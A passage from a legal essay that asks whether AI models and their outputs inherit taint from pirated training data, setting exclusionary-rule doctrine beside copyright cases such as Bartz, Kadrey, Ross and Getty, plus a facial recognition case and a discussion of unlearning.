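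Current American doctrine therefore fits the conditional view. Judges exclude the evidence because letting the police benefit from it would encourage more illegal searches, and they usually admit it when excluding it wouldn't discourage them. The judicial integrity rationale is closer to the inheritance view, because it gives a reason to reject evidence even when doing so won't change anyone's behaviour. But even then the objection is to the court using the evidence, which doesn't imply that the evidence would be tainted in every other use.

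English judges have more discretion. Under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, they may exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair, and they consider how the police obtained it, among other circumstances. In *R v Khan* (1996), police had secretly fixed a listening device to a private house, and the case against Khan rested almost entirely on the recording. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the trial judge had been entitled to admit it. An English lawyer who learned that an AI model's capability had been wrongfully acquired would probably first ask how serious the wrong was and what the model would be used for.

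### Models that learn from other models

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose adapting the American doctrine to copyright. They concede that copyright law currently has no such rule. Courts generally ask whether the finished product infringes, and an unlawful step in making it does not automatically make it infringing.

Mukherjee and Chang worry that infringement will become hard to prove. An author who sues normally has to show that the defendant had access to her work and that the new work is substantially similar to it. Suppose company A trains a model on pirated novels. Company B then has A's model write ten million stories, filters out any that resemble a real novel, and trains its own model on the rest. B never handled a pirated file, and an author who compares B's outputs with her novel may find no evidence to show a judge. If company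 C trains on B's outputs, infringement is even harder to prove. Mukherjee and Chang call this "copyright laundering" and propose changing who has to prove what.

The rule applies once a court finds that training the original model infringed copyright. The developer may have obtained the works unlawfully, or it may have used lawful copies in a way that fair use did not cover. Mukherjee and Chang's main example is a 2025 ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. An accusation is not enough, and presumably a settlement isn't either, so a developer could keep every later model outside the rule by settling with the copyright holders before judgment.

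After such a finding, the presumption of taint extends to any dataset or model "principally derived" from the original model. The presumption covers a later model if its developer started from the original's weights, merged them with another model's, or used the original as the teacher in distillation. It also covers a later model if a material share of its training data consists of the original's outputs. If a model is made of separate components, called experts, a court could treat only the affected ones as tainted. Fine-tuning a lawfully trained model on a company's own documents would normally fall outside the rule.

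The author must first make an initial case on both points. The burden then shifts to the developer, who must at least produce some evidence of a clean history. Mukherjee and Chang would go further and have the developer lose if the judge is undecided, because only the developer has the records. They point to US patent law, which can require a manufacturer to prove that it did not use a patented process when outsiders cannot find out. The shifting burden also resembles *Nardone*, where the accused had to show the illegal taps and their connection to the case before the government had to show an independent origin for its evidence.

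A developer can rebut the presumption in two ways. It can prove a clean lineage with a "Provenance Packet", which might contain licences, digitally fingerprinted lists of every training dataset, and a record of which earlier models contributed to the weights. Or it can prove that it has removed the taint, either by retraining from scratch on clean data or by "unlearning", which covers techniques meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Independent auditors would have to check the result. Filtering the original model's outputs for obvious copies would not count, because the laundering itself relies on that kind of filtering.

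If a developer fails to do either, the court could disable the affected component, order a royalty, or take profits attributable to the infringement. It could also ban the model for as long as lawful development would have taken or, only in exceptional cases, order its destruction.

### Which link the proposal measures

Suppose a court finds that training a model on the thousand stolen works was infringement, and another company distils that model. The presumption covers all of the new model because it is "principally derived" from the old one, even though 99.9% of the works used to train the old one were licensed. Under the proposal, the presumption depends on how much the second model derives from the first, but it should depend more on how much either model derives from the stolen works.

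Criminal courts do consider whether evidence came from an illegal search. If police search 1,001 houses, 1,000 of them with valid warrants, a judge excludes only the evidence from the one illegal search. Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, a developer can rebut by showing that the lineage is clean or that it has cleaned the model, but not by showing that the stolen works made no difference to the medical answers. The developer can dispute causation only when the court chooses a remedy, by trying to show which profits came from something other than the infringement.

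The legal scholar Mark Lemley had already suggested a test for tainted products in intellectual property that directly includes contribution. As Mukherjee and Chang summarise it, a court would consider the infringer's state of mind, how likely the infringement was to be detected, and how much the final product added of its own. They think this is unworkable for chains of models, where intentions are spread across many teams and nobody can say what one input contributed. They may be right that contribution is hard to measure, but that is a reason to make the developer measure it and doesn't obviously justify ignoring it.

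### The exceptions applied to a model

The limits on the exclusionary rule all have rough equivalents for AI, but the proposal adopts only some of them.

| Limit in criminal cases | Equivalent for a model | Treatment by Mukherjee and Chang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent source | The developer trains on clean data, without the tainted model's weights or outputs | Rebuts the presumption |
| Inevitable discovery | The developer would have licensed the same works anyway | Not a rebuttal, though a temporary ban could reflect it |
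| Attenuation | Years of other people's choices and new data separate the model from the theft | Relevant only to whether the model is "principally derived" |
| Good faith | A company checks a model's history carefully, and the history is false | May reduce damages or soften an order |
| Only the person wronged may object | An author cannot complain about the theft of someone else's book | The person suing must still show a concrete injury |

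Retraining on clean data is the easiest case. It is like the warrant in *Murray*, provided the developer starts again and doesn't use the old model to choose or label the new data. An openly licensed model can help to show that the capability could be acquired this way, but under *Murray* the developer would have to have actually done so.

Inevitable discovery also needs care, because almost any developer could say that it would have bought the books if it had been unable to steal them. The searchers in *Nix* were already at work, so a fair equivalent would be a developer that was already negotiating a license for those books and had the budget to pay for it. Mukherjee and Chang note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case, buying books later did not excuse the earlier piracy.

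Mukherjee and Chang compare purging a model to attenuation, but the analogy is strained. Attenuated evidence still comes from the illegal search, and the court admits it because of the time that has passed or the events that came in between. A developer that successfully unlearns the stolen books has removed all or most of the connection to them. Real attenuation would mean that a fifth-generation model is less tainted than a second-generation one simply because more time and events separate it from the theft. Mukherjee and Chang have good reason to resist this, since someone trying to launder stolen material would build a long chain of models. The *Brown* factors, which consider purpose, help address this problem. A company that adds generations to hide its sources is acting purposefully, which counts against attenuation, while a university that unknowingly builds on a distant descendant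 is not.

### A developer is not a police officer

The exclusionary rule restrains the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals broke into a man's desk and safe and gave his papers to federal officials. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the papers because no official had taken part in the theft. A developer that downloads pirated books seems much closer to those private individuals than to the police.

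A defender of the proposal can answer that copyright law already binds private companies, so the proposal needs to borrow only the reasoning about deterrence. That reasoning may even suit companies better, because an officer loses little personally when a judge excludes a gun, whereas a developer that cannot sell its model loses its main reason for taking the books. But the Court adopted exclusion in *Mapp* partly because other remedies against the police had proved worthless, and authors seem to have better remedies. *Bartz* led to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion, and if payments on that scale deter piracy, there is less need to take action against every later model as well.

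Another objection is that excluding evidence doesn't destroy it, and the prosecutor may still convict the defendant with other evidence. An order against a model could take it away from everyone who uses it. Mukherjee and Chang's range of remedies partly answers this objection. A royalty, for example, is milder than exclusion because the developer goes on using the model. But they would also make it unlawful to deploy an unrebutted model *or its outputs* commercially. The analogy with evidence fails here, because excluding heroin from Toy's trial did not make every later use of it a new wrong against him.

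Users may also have built a business on a model without knowing its history. The exclusionary rule, too, harms innocent people, most obviously a crime victim whose attacker goes free. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, complained in 1926 that the criminal would escape "because the constable has blundered". Courts that accept this harm can't reject the proposal merely because bystanders would suffer, and Mukherjee and Chang would let judges consider users' reliance. This seems adequate for a patient who received a correct answer last year, since none of the remedies would take it back. A hospital that runs its records through the model could lose a great deal from a ban, which is a good reason for the court to order a royalty instead.

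Mukherjee and Chang also answer the objection that their rule would discourage innovation. They reply that music companies developed licensed streaming after courts shut down Napster, a file-sharing service, and that developers would similarly find lawful data. They argue that fair use would still apply, because a court would consider it when deciding whether the original training infringed. If it did, a later model's valuable new purpose could not excuse the infringement, a limit they accept as necessary to prevent laundering.

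Oddly, whether the original model is a poisonous tree would depend on the law of the country where the copying took place. Two developers could train on the same books in the same way, one under a European exception for text and data mining and the other in breach of American law. The presumption would then apply only to models derived from the second developer's model.

### Faces collected from the web

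Clearview AI sells facial recognition searches to American police forces, using billions of photographs it gathered without telling the people in them. If collecting the photographs was wrong, a defendant might argue that a match, and everything police find by following it, is the fruit of that wrong.

The best-documented recent case is *State v. Tolbert* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025). Street cameras in Cleveland recorded a fatal shooting. A week later, detectives saw a man on a live camera who resembled the gunman, and they obtained pictures of him from a shop. A regional intelligence centre ran the pictures through Clearview's facial recognition software and returned Qeyeon Tolbert's name as a lead. The centre warned in its report that such results were only leads and that police should not use them in any court filing. A detective applied for a search warrant, stating that police had "received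 an identification" but not mentioning facial recognition. Officers searched Tolbert's apartment and found a pistol and a black Adidas outfit.

The trial judge compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant and suppressed all evidence from the search. In September 2025 the appeals court reversed that decision and sent the case back. It held that the judge should have decided whether the detective had made false statements knowingly or recklessly, and whether the rest of the application justified the search without them. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which several civil liberties groups filed in April, defends a suppression order in a further appeal by the state.

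This argument relies on the fruit-of-the-poisonous-tree doctrine, but the alleged misconduct is a misleading application to a judge. The ACLU mentions that Clearview scraped its photographs from the internet, though the picture that matched was apparently a police booking photo. Its argument rests on how often the technology makes mistakes and how little the detective disclosed, so it would have been much the same if everyone in the database had consented.

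Other recent rulings also concern reliability and disclosure. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a man to sue a detective over an arrest that allegedly rested on a match alone. In a New Jersey murder case that the privacy group EPIC describes, the defendant asked for details of the search so that his lawyers could test its accuracy, and the trial court granted his request.

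A defendant who did challenge the scraping would face two of the limits on the rule. Clearview is a private company, so *Burdeau* would probably allow prosecutors to use the evidence unless the police had directed the collection. Most of the people with a grievance about the database are also not parties to the case, and the defendant could not object on their behalf, just as Payner could not object for the banker. Judicial integrity would give the defendant a better argument, because the state would be relying on photographs that the company had no right to collect, but the Supreme Court has mostly abandoned that rationale. The people in the photographs have instead sued Clearview directly. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, a federal appeals court has thrown out a settlement of their claims, partly because it offered many of them so little.

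### An illegally recorded call on the radio

Evidence law restricts the officials who did wrong, but *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) dealt with people who received illegally obtained material and had no part in obtaining it. During a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school district, someone illegally intercepted a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. The unknown eavesdropper left a tape of the call in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host who played it on air.

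Federal law prohibited people from disclosing a call that they knew, or had reason to know, had been intercepted illegally. The Supreme Court assumed that Vopper had reason to know, but held that the First Amendment protected him because he had played no part in the interception, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had broadcast something of public concern. The government argued that punishing publishers would remove the incentive to eavesdrop. The Court replied that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it, and cited *Ferber* as a rare exception.

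Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, joined on narrower grounds, stressing that the speakers were public figures and that the call included a threat of violence. The decision therefore doesn't create a general right to use material that someone else obtained illegally.

The user who asks a model a medical question is in a better position than Vopper. The user had no part in taking the books and usually has no reason to suspect that anyone stole them, and the answer reveals nobody's private conversation. Company B, which trained its model on ten million stories from A's model, is harder to judge. It did not steal the books either, but it chose its source, whereas Vopper received one tape that he had not asked for. If B paid A for the stories, it also gave A another reason to have stolen the books.

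## Copyright liability for the copy, the model and the output

Company B never handled a pirated novel, and its stories don't resemble any, so an author would have little basis for a claim against it under current copyright law. Copyright gives authors control over certain acts, chiefly copying a work, distributing copies and adapting it. Someone who does one of these things without permission infringes copyright, even by accident, unless a defence applies. A judge therefore has to look for an infringing act at each stage: when the developer acquires its copies, when training sets the weights, and when the model produces an output. An infringement at one stage may make a later one easier to prove or harder to excuse, but the author still has to prove each one.

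The main American defence is fair use, which judges assess by weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original;
- the nature of the work, since copying a news report is easier to justify than copying a poem;
- how much of the work the user copied;
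- the effect on the market for the work.

A critic who quotes four lines of a poem in a review does well on most of these. The critic has copied little, and nobody will read the review instead of the book. (A harsh review may still ruin sales, but judges do not count that kind of harm.)

### The copy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later began buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. It kept the files in a central library, which it drew on for training. Three authors sued, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on the different copies in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He held that copying books to train the models was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use because it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one, but keeping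 the pirated books in a permanent library was not. Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it.

This ruling is close to the separation view. Alsup excused the training even though some of the copies Anthropic made for it came from stolen files, and he treated the download as a separate wrong.

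Anthropic settled the claims about the pirated library for $1.5 billion. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. The company will pay about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered, according to *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026). Silicon Canals, a technology news site, notes that the ruling on training still stands after the settlement but does not bind other courts.

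Anthropic's settlement with authors requires it to destroy the books it downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with its copies of those files, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It does not have to destroy any model. The authors gave up claims about Anthropic's past conduct, but they can still sue over outputs that reproduce their books. Anthropic said as part of the settlement that it had not used pirated works to build any model it released to the public, although news reports often describe the case as one about training Claude on pirated books. The case ended before trial, so no jury examined Anthropic's statement.

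US law lets the owner of a registered work claim between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, whatever the infringer later does with it. At the settlement's rate, the developer that took 1,000 stolen works would owe about $3 million, regardless of how much, if anything, the model learned from them. The payment is for taking the works, so it doesn't indicate whether the medical answer is acceptable.

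Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries to train its Llama models, and thirteen authors argued that this alone should defeat its fair use defence. Chhabria disagreed. Unlike Alsup, he did not treat downloading as a use separate from the training. Meta downloaded the books to train on them, and since he found the training transformative, he thought the download was too.

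Chhabria left two ways for a pirated source to matter. It might show bad faith, if bad faith is relevant at all, and it might weigh against the developer if the downloading helped the pirate libraries continue copying. The authors had offered no evidence that it did. The second possibility applies the market argument from *Ferber* to books, and it has the same weakness when a developer takes files from a free site and pays nobody. It looks stronger where the developer's computers sent pieces of the files to other downloaders, as file-sharing software often does. The authors' separate claim that Meta had distributed their books in this way was still pending after the ruling.

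Meta won partly because the authors had built a poor case. Chhabria thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The U.S. Copyright Office had taken a similar view of market harm in its May 2025 report, which does not bind judges. The Office also said that knowingly using pirated sources should count against the developer but not decide the case, which is somewhere between the two judges' positions.

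Under Alsup's approach, the developer with 1,000 stolen works would be liable for the downloads but not for the training. Under Chhabria's, the developer might be liable for neither, or for both if the model's outputs hurt the authors' sales. Alsup's method seems better suited to the question of taint, because a good later purpose doesn't excuse a theft under it when the developer could have paid instead. But it requires a judge to treat a download and the training it was for as separate acts, which is somewhat artificial if the developer wanted the book only for training.

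### A search engine trained on headnotes

The clearest test so far is Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, which involved neither a pirate site nor a generative model. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of judgments, and its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each judgment. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question in ordinary English. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the 2025 trial opinion from the District of Delaware.

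Ross then hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The program learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. The writers took many questions from headnotes. For example, a headnote might state that a landlord who accepts late rent keeps the right to evict, and a writer could turn that into a question with few changes. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had already linked to the headnote.

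When users typed a question, Ross's search engine returned quotations from judgments, which are in the public domain, and never showed them a headnote. Ross still lost, which suggests that a non-infringing output does not excuse the copying behind it.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the trial judge's ruling that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was infringement and not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges first held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, because an editor had to decide which points mattered and how to word them.

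Ross argued that its purpose was different because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross used them only in training. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same. The judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best", as Brinsa recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

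Ross relied on two groups of earlier cases. In the first, Google had scanned whole libraries to build a tool for searching inside books, which could lead readers to buy them. Ross's tool sent nobody to Westlaw. In the second, software companies had copied a rival's code because they had no other way to learn how to make their own programs work with it. Ross could have written its own questions from the about ten million judgments it already had. Its lawyer admitted this when Judge Montgomery-Reeves asked him at oral argument, according to the transcript in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026). The judges answered that "ease is not a justification for copying".

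Under the inevitable discovery doctrine, a lawful route to the same result helps the police, but it hurt Ross's case because it showed that the copying was unnecessary.

The evidence that Ross was a substitute for Westlaw was unusually plain. Ross advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched. At the hearing, Judge Emil Bove asked several times what would have looked different to a lawyer logging in. Ross's lawyer eventually conceded that, for finding a case, the two were "at some level" the same. The judges held that the market factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a replacement for Westlaw in the same market.

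Ross also pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That is roughly 22,000, so the 2,243 in the judgment are only those where no reasonable juror could have doubted the copying.) The judges were not persuaded, because each headnote is a complete work. Ross's percentage is a share of the owner's works, whereas the 0.1% of stolen works in the running example is a share of what the developer trained on. The 2,243 headnotes correspond to about 9% of Ross's 25,000 questions, so they probably contributed far more to Ross's product than a thousand pictures among a million contribute to a large model.

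Ross's wrong was copying the headnotes, and the ruling doesn't pass that taint on to the output. It doesn't make the quoted passages infringing, or put a lawyer who cited one of them in the wrong. If Ross had written its questions directly from the judgments, its search engine might have returned exactly the same passages to the same lawyers, and Thomson Reuters would have had no case. This is close to the puzzle of the two identical pictures. If anything, the court judged the copying by the product, since Ross lost its excuse for the earlier copying because of what it meant to sell.

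Within days of the ruling, Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want their work to be widely read, published *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), which argues that the judges got "merger" wrong and harmed fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect a form of words when there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. An editor who has to summarise a point of law accurately and briefly, in words close to the judge's own, has few choices. If this criticism is right, Ross took nothing that Thomson Reuters owned, so there was no earlier wrong to count against the output.

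The group's other objection matters more for AI. In a brief filed before the ruling, Authors Alliance (2025) argued that copying a work to extract facts and ideas is highly transformative even if the original never appears in the output. Users of Ross's product saw none of the editors' prose, so the product competed with Westlaw by finding cases well, and copyright doesn't normally protect a company from that kind of competition. This is a serious point about market harm, but it is weaker as a defence of the copying, because Ross could have competed in the same way without copying the headnotes.

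The trial judge had also counted harm to a possible market for headnotes as AI training data. Ross's lawyer called this circular, since the owner of any work could claim it would have liked to charge for the disputed use. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost training fees for much the same reason.

The ruling has several limits. Ross's tool wrote nothing new, and the judges described it as not generative. They left open whether a headnote that simply repeats a judge's words would be protected. The ruling binds federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, but not those in New York or California, where most of the large cases are. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026) states his view in the title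 of his piece for the Copyright Alliance, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Brinsa thinks it is a mistake to read the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT.

Brinsa seems right about the holding, and Madigan has a point about the method. A chatbot that writes poems, recipes and legal memos has no single purpose to compare with a headnote's. But a developer that trained a medical assistant on a publisher's textbooks and sold it to the hospitals that buy those textbooks would be in much the same position as Ross.

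### Good faith

In a footnote, the Third Circuit said that, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use, it counted against Ross. According to Brinsa, the company had tried to get into Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a lawyer in solo practice. Another used a student account and hid that he worked for a competitor.

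The Supreme Court has given conflicting signals on whether bad faith weighs against a fair use defence. In 1985 it ruled against the magazine *The Nation* for printing extracts from a stolen manuscript of President Gerald Ford's memoirs, and wrote that fair use presupposes good faith. In 1994 it held that a band's request for permission, which had been refused, did not count against its fair use defence. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021) it expressed scepticism about whether bad faith has any role. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Ross argued in its lawsuit with Thomson Reuters that the 2021 opinion strongly suggests bad faith is irrelevant, while Thomson Reuters replied that if bad faith ever mattered, it mattered in this case.

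Thomson Reuters also complained more broadly that Ross acted in bad faith by getting the content through LegalEase after Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Authors Alliance had answered that a refusal cannot by itself show bad faith. That seems right, because otherwise a company that asks first would be worse off than one that never asks. The footnote is about lying, such as lying about who you are to get a password, which is different from going ahead after a refusal.

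Judges have good reason to ignore bad faith entirely, because fair use exists to benefit the public, and a reader learns as much from a critical biography whether or not its author obtained the subject's letters properly. But a judge who ignores bad faith lets a developer gain an advantage over honest rivals through deceit. The market factor already covers much of what people dislike about pirated sources, because each pirated book is a copy that the developer didn't buy. Considering bad faith adds most when there was no sale to lose, as when the owner would not have sold to that developer at any price.

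Judge Sidney Stein may soon have to decide how much bad faith counts against fair use. He is handling the combined lawsuits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, and the defendants have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. The authors accuse OpenAI of downloading pirated books. In a brief supporting them, the Copyright Alliance cites *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), a decision of the appeals court whose rulings bind Stein. (Ross Institute is unrelated to Ross Intelligence.) In that case, critics of a self-improvement group had published parts of its secret course manual, which a former participant had given them despite a promise of confidentiality. The court held that bad faith belongs in the first fair use factor, so the authors can fairly ask Stein to consider it. But the court also refused to stop the critics from publishing, so bad faith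 alone does not decide whether a use is fair.

The defendants argue, as quoted in the brief, that "fair use applies for all the same reasons" as in earlier cases, and they rely on both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. *Kadrey* helps them more on pirated sources, because Chhabria judged the download by the purpose of the training. *Bartz* helps them on training but gives the authors their best argument about the downloads. The Copyright Alliance tells Stein that relying on either case is a mistake.

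### The weights

A developer can delete its training files and keep selling the weights, so it matters whether the weights are themselves a copy. An English judge and a German court gave seemingly contradictory answers a week apart in November 2025.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It kept a claim about imports. Under English law, a trader can be liable for knowingly dealing in an imported article that is an "infringing copy", and an article can qualify if making it in the United Kingdom would have been an infringement. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion involved copying its photographs, so the finished model was an infringing copy even if no photograph remained in it.

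This is almost exactly the inheritance view of a model, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it. She accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could count as an article, but held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs, so it made no difference that the developer had copied photographs while producing the weights. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

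In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. The court reasoned that texts of that length do not reappear by chance, so the model must have memorised them. It held that memorised lyrics are a reproduction even though they exist only as numerical values spread across the weights, much as a compressed music file is still a recording. It also held that the European exception allowing copying for text and data mining covers analysing works, but not storing them permanently in a model. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal when it was issued.

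The two courts disagree less than the headlines suggested. Getty had not tried to show that its photographs were inside the model, while GEMA could point to output that reproduced the lyrics. Both judgments depend on what the weights contain, and neither court held that weights infringe merely because the developer copied works while making them. The Munich reasoning would apply equally if OpenAI had bought every songbook, because buying a songbook does not give the buyer the right to store its contents in a product and repeat them to the public.

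Under American law, copying is not infringement if it is fair use. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that each trained model retained compressed copies of their books, but he held that the training was fair use. A US court could therefore agree with the Munich court that the weights contain a copy and still find no infringement.

In the running example, the near copy (output (a)) is good evidence that the weights contain the stolen picture. If they do, they are like an anthology with one pirated poem. The publisher infringes by selling the anthology, but the pirated poem doesn't make the other poems infringing. Similarly, the wrong done in copying a work extends to the weights only if the model has memorised that work. Licensed works can also create liability if the licence covered only training.

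### The output

To show that an output infringes, an author has to prove that it derives from the protected work and that the two are "substantially similar". Judges apply several versions of the similarity test, but they generally set aside what copyright doesn't protect, such as facts, ideas, general style and stock scenes, and then ask whether an ordinary observer would think the rest had been taken. Two people who independently write the same sentence do not infringe each other's copyright. Copying somewhere in an output's history is therefore necessary for the output to infringe, but it is not enough without substantial similarity.

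A wrongful acquisition can still help the author as evidence. Authors often struggle to prove that the defendant had access to their work, and a record of the developer downloading it from a pirate site is strong evidence of access. They must still prove similarity.

Some early plaintiffs tried to avoid that. The US statute defines a derivative work as one "based upon" existing works, such as a translation or a film of a novel, and only the copyright owner may authorise one. Since a model learns everything it can do from its training data, the plaintiffs argued, every output is based upon that data. Their argument can be set out like this:

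1. A work based upon a protected work, made without permission, infringes.
2. A model's outputs all result from everything in its training data.
3. Whatever results from a work is based upon it.
4. So every output infringes the copyright in every protected work in the training data.

Judges have rejected premise 3. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of a lawsuit by artists against Stability AI and others. The artists had conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training image, and he doubted that a claim about derivative works could succeed without similarity. The next month, at an earlier stage of *Kadrey*, Chhabria rejected the argument that authors need not show any similarity if the developer had copied their books in full. Martínez-Olguín rejected the same argument against OpenAI in February 2024, because the authors had not identified any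 output that resembled their books.

These rulings follow an older principle that a work is not derivative unless it has substantially copied an earlier one. An appeals court held this in *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), where a playwright claimed that the film *E.T.* derived from her musical. Without that limit, a novelist who learned to write by reading a thousand novels would need permission for each of them. The limit is even more necessary for a model, since under the plaintiffs' theory the owners of millions of works could each sue over the same output, even a soup recipe.

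Copyright law has one rule that resembles taint. If someone uses protected material unlawfully in a new work, the statute denies them copyright in any part that contains it. A person who writes an unauthorised sequel, for example, may be unable to stop others from copying it. The rule covers only the parts in which the earlier material appears, so it wouldn't apply to an output that contained no trace of a stolen training file.

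Output (a), the near copy, reproduces most of what the artist drew and very probably infringes, unless the particular use is fair. The theft makes little difference, because the same picture from a lawfully acquired file would infringe too. Outputs that are not near copies may also infringe. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss claims about ChatGPT's detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and its outline for a sequel, because a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar to George R. R. Martin's novels.

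Output (b), the new picture in the artist's style, probably doesn't infringe, because copyright doesn't protect a style. The artist would have a better claim if it also borrowed a distinctive character or composition. Chhabria thought that a large number of competing works might keep the training from being fair use, even if none of them closely resembled the originals. Alsup had dismissed that worry by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce competing books. Under Chhabria's theory, many pictures like (b) could together make the developer's copying for training unlawful, even though each picture remained lawful for the person who asked for it.

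Output (c), the medical answer, is lawful under any of these approaches. Nobody owns the fact that two drugs interact, and the answer doesn't repeat anyone's description of it. If one of the stolen works was a medical textbook and the developer sells the model to the textbook's readers, the reasoning in *Ross* would help the publisher challenge the training, but it would not give the publisher a claim against the patient.

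### Filtering a model afterwards

Developers often respond to copyright liability after training by placing a filter between the model and the user or by changing the weights to remove the influence of certain works. In an April 2026 paper, Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that no such measure can cure what happened earlier, even if it works perfectly. They reason that the infringement was complete when it occurred, that the weights remain a copy, and that contract and unfair competition law apply regardless of what copyright law allows.

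The claim about completed acts is right for the download, which Judge Alsup treated as a separate wrong in *Bartz*. But the claim would still be true if the developer had never trained a model, so it gives no reason to object to an output.

For training, the paper assumes that unauthorised use infringes. In support, it notes that a computer makes copies in memory each time it loads the data, and that generative models compete with the works they learn from. Neither point shows that the copying isn't fair use. The paper cites *Bartz* as a sign that using pirated sources seriously weakens a fair use defence, but gives little weight to the part of the order that excused the training. It also cites a Hamburg decision on LAION for the view that downloading images to build a dataset is reproduction, though LAION won that case because the court applied an exception for scientific research. The *Ross*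 ruling, which came five months after the paper, considerably strengthens the paper's position against developers who copy from a direct competitor, but does much less to strengthen it against other developers.

Filters can also affect whether the training was lawful. In *Bartz*, Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to stop infringing text from getting through, and the authors did not allege that any had. Judge Alsup said that it would have been a different case if they had. The Copyright Office likewise thinks that effective limits on what a model can output make it easier to justify copying whole works. The paper's claim that compliance depends on "data lineage, not the outputs" is therefore overstated, at least in the United States. However, a judge has to assess a filter as part of the use only if the developer planned it before training, and one added after the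 first lawsuit looks more like an attempt to make up for copying already done.

The claim that the weights remain a copy depends on which measure the developer chose to stop the model from reproducing the work. Under the US statute, something is a copy if a person can perceive the work in it, directly or with the help of a machine. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a filter does not change this, because the work is still in the weights and a determined engineer could extract it. That argument is persuasive for a filter, because the model could output the stolen novel again if someone switched the filter off.

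The argument for calling the weights a copy is much less persuasive when the weights themselves have been perfectly cleaned. If the paper's assumption of a perfect clean-up holds for the altered weights without a filter, no request can extract the stolen novel from the cleaned model more easily than from a model never trained on it. An engineer might conceivably find some trace by examining the weights directly, but would have to show that it amounted to the novel's protected expression. Otherwise, the reason for calling the weights a copy no longer applies, and only the completed acts of downloading and training remain as possible grounds for liability.

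Contract law gives the paper's argument firmer support against the developer, because a filter doesn't undo the breach if the developer promised to use a dataset only for research and then used it for something else. But a contract generally binds only the people who made it. The developer's customers made no such promise, so they don't breach the contract by receiving an answer from the model.

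## Orders to delete models and exclude goods made wrongfully

Unlike contracts, some laws can affect an innocent buyer because of how the goods were made. A shop that imports ten thousand shirts can lose them all because a stranger in another country forced people to pick the cotton, even if the shirts are just as good as those made without forced labor. Import bans of this kind are probably the closest ordinary commercial law comes to the inheritance view.

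### Goods made with forced labour

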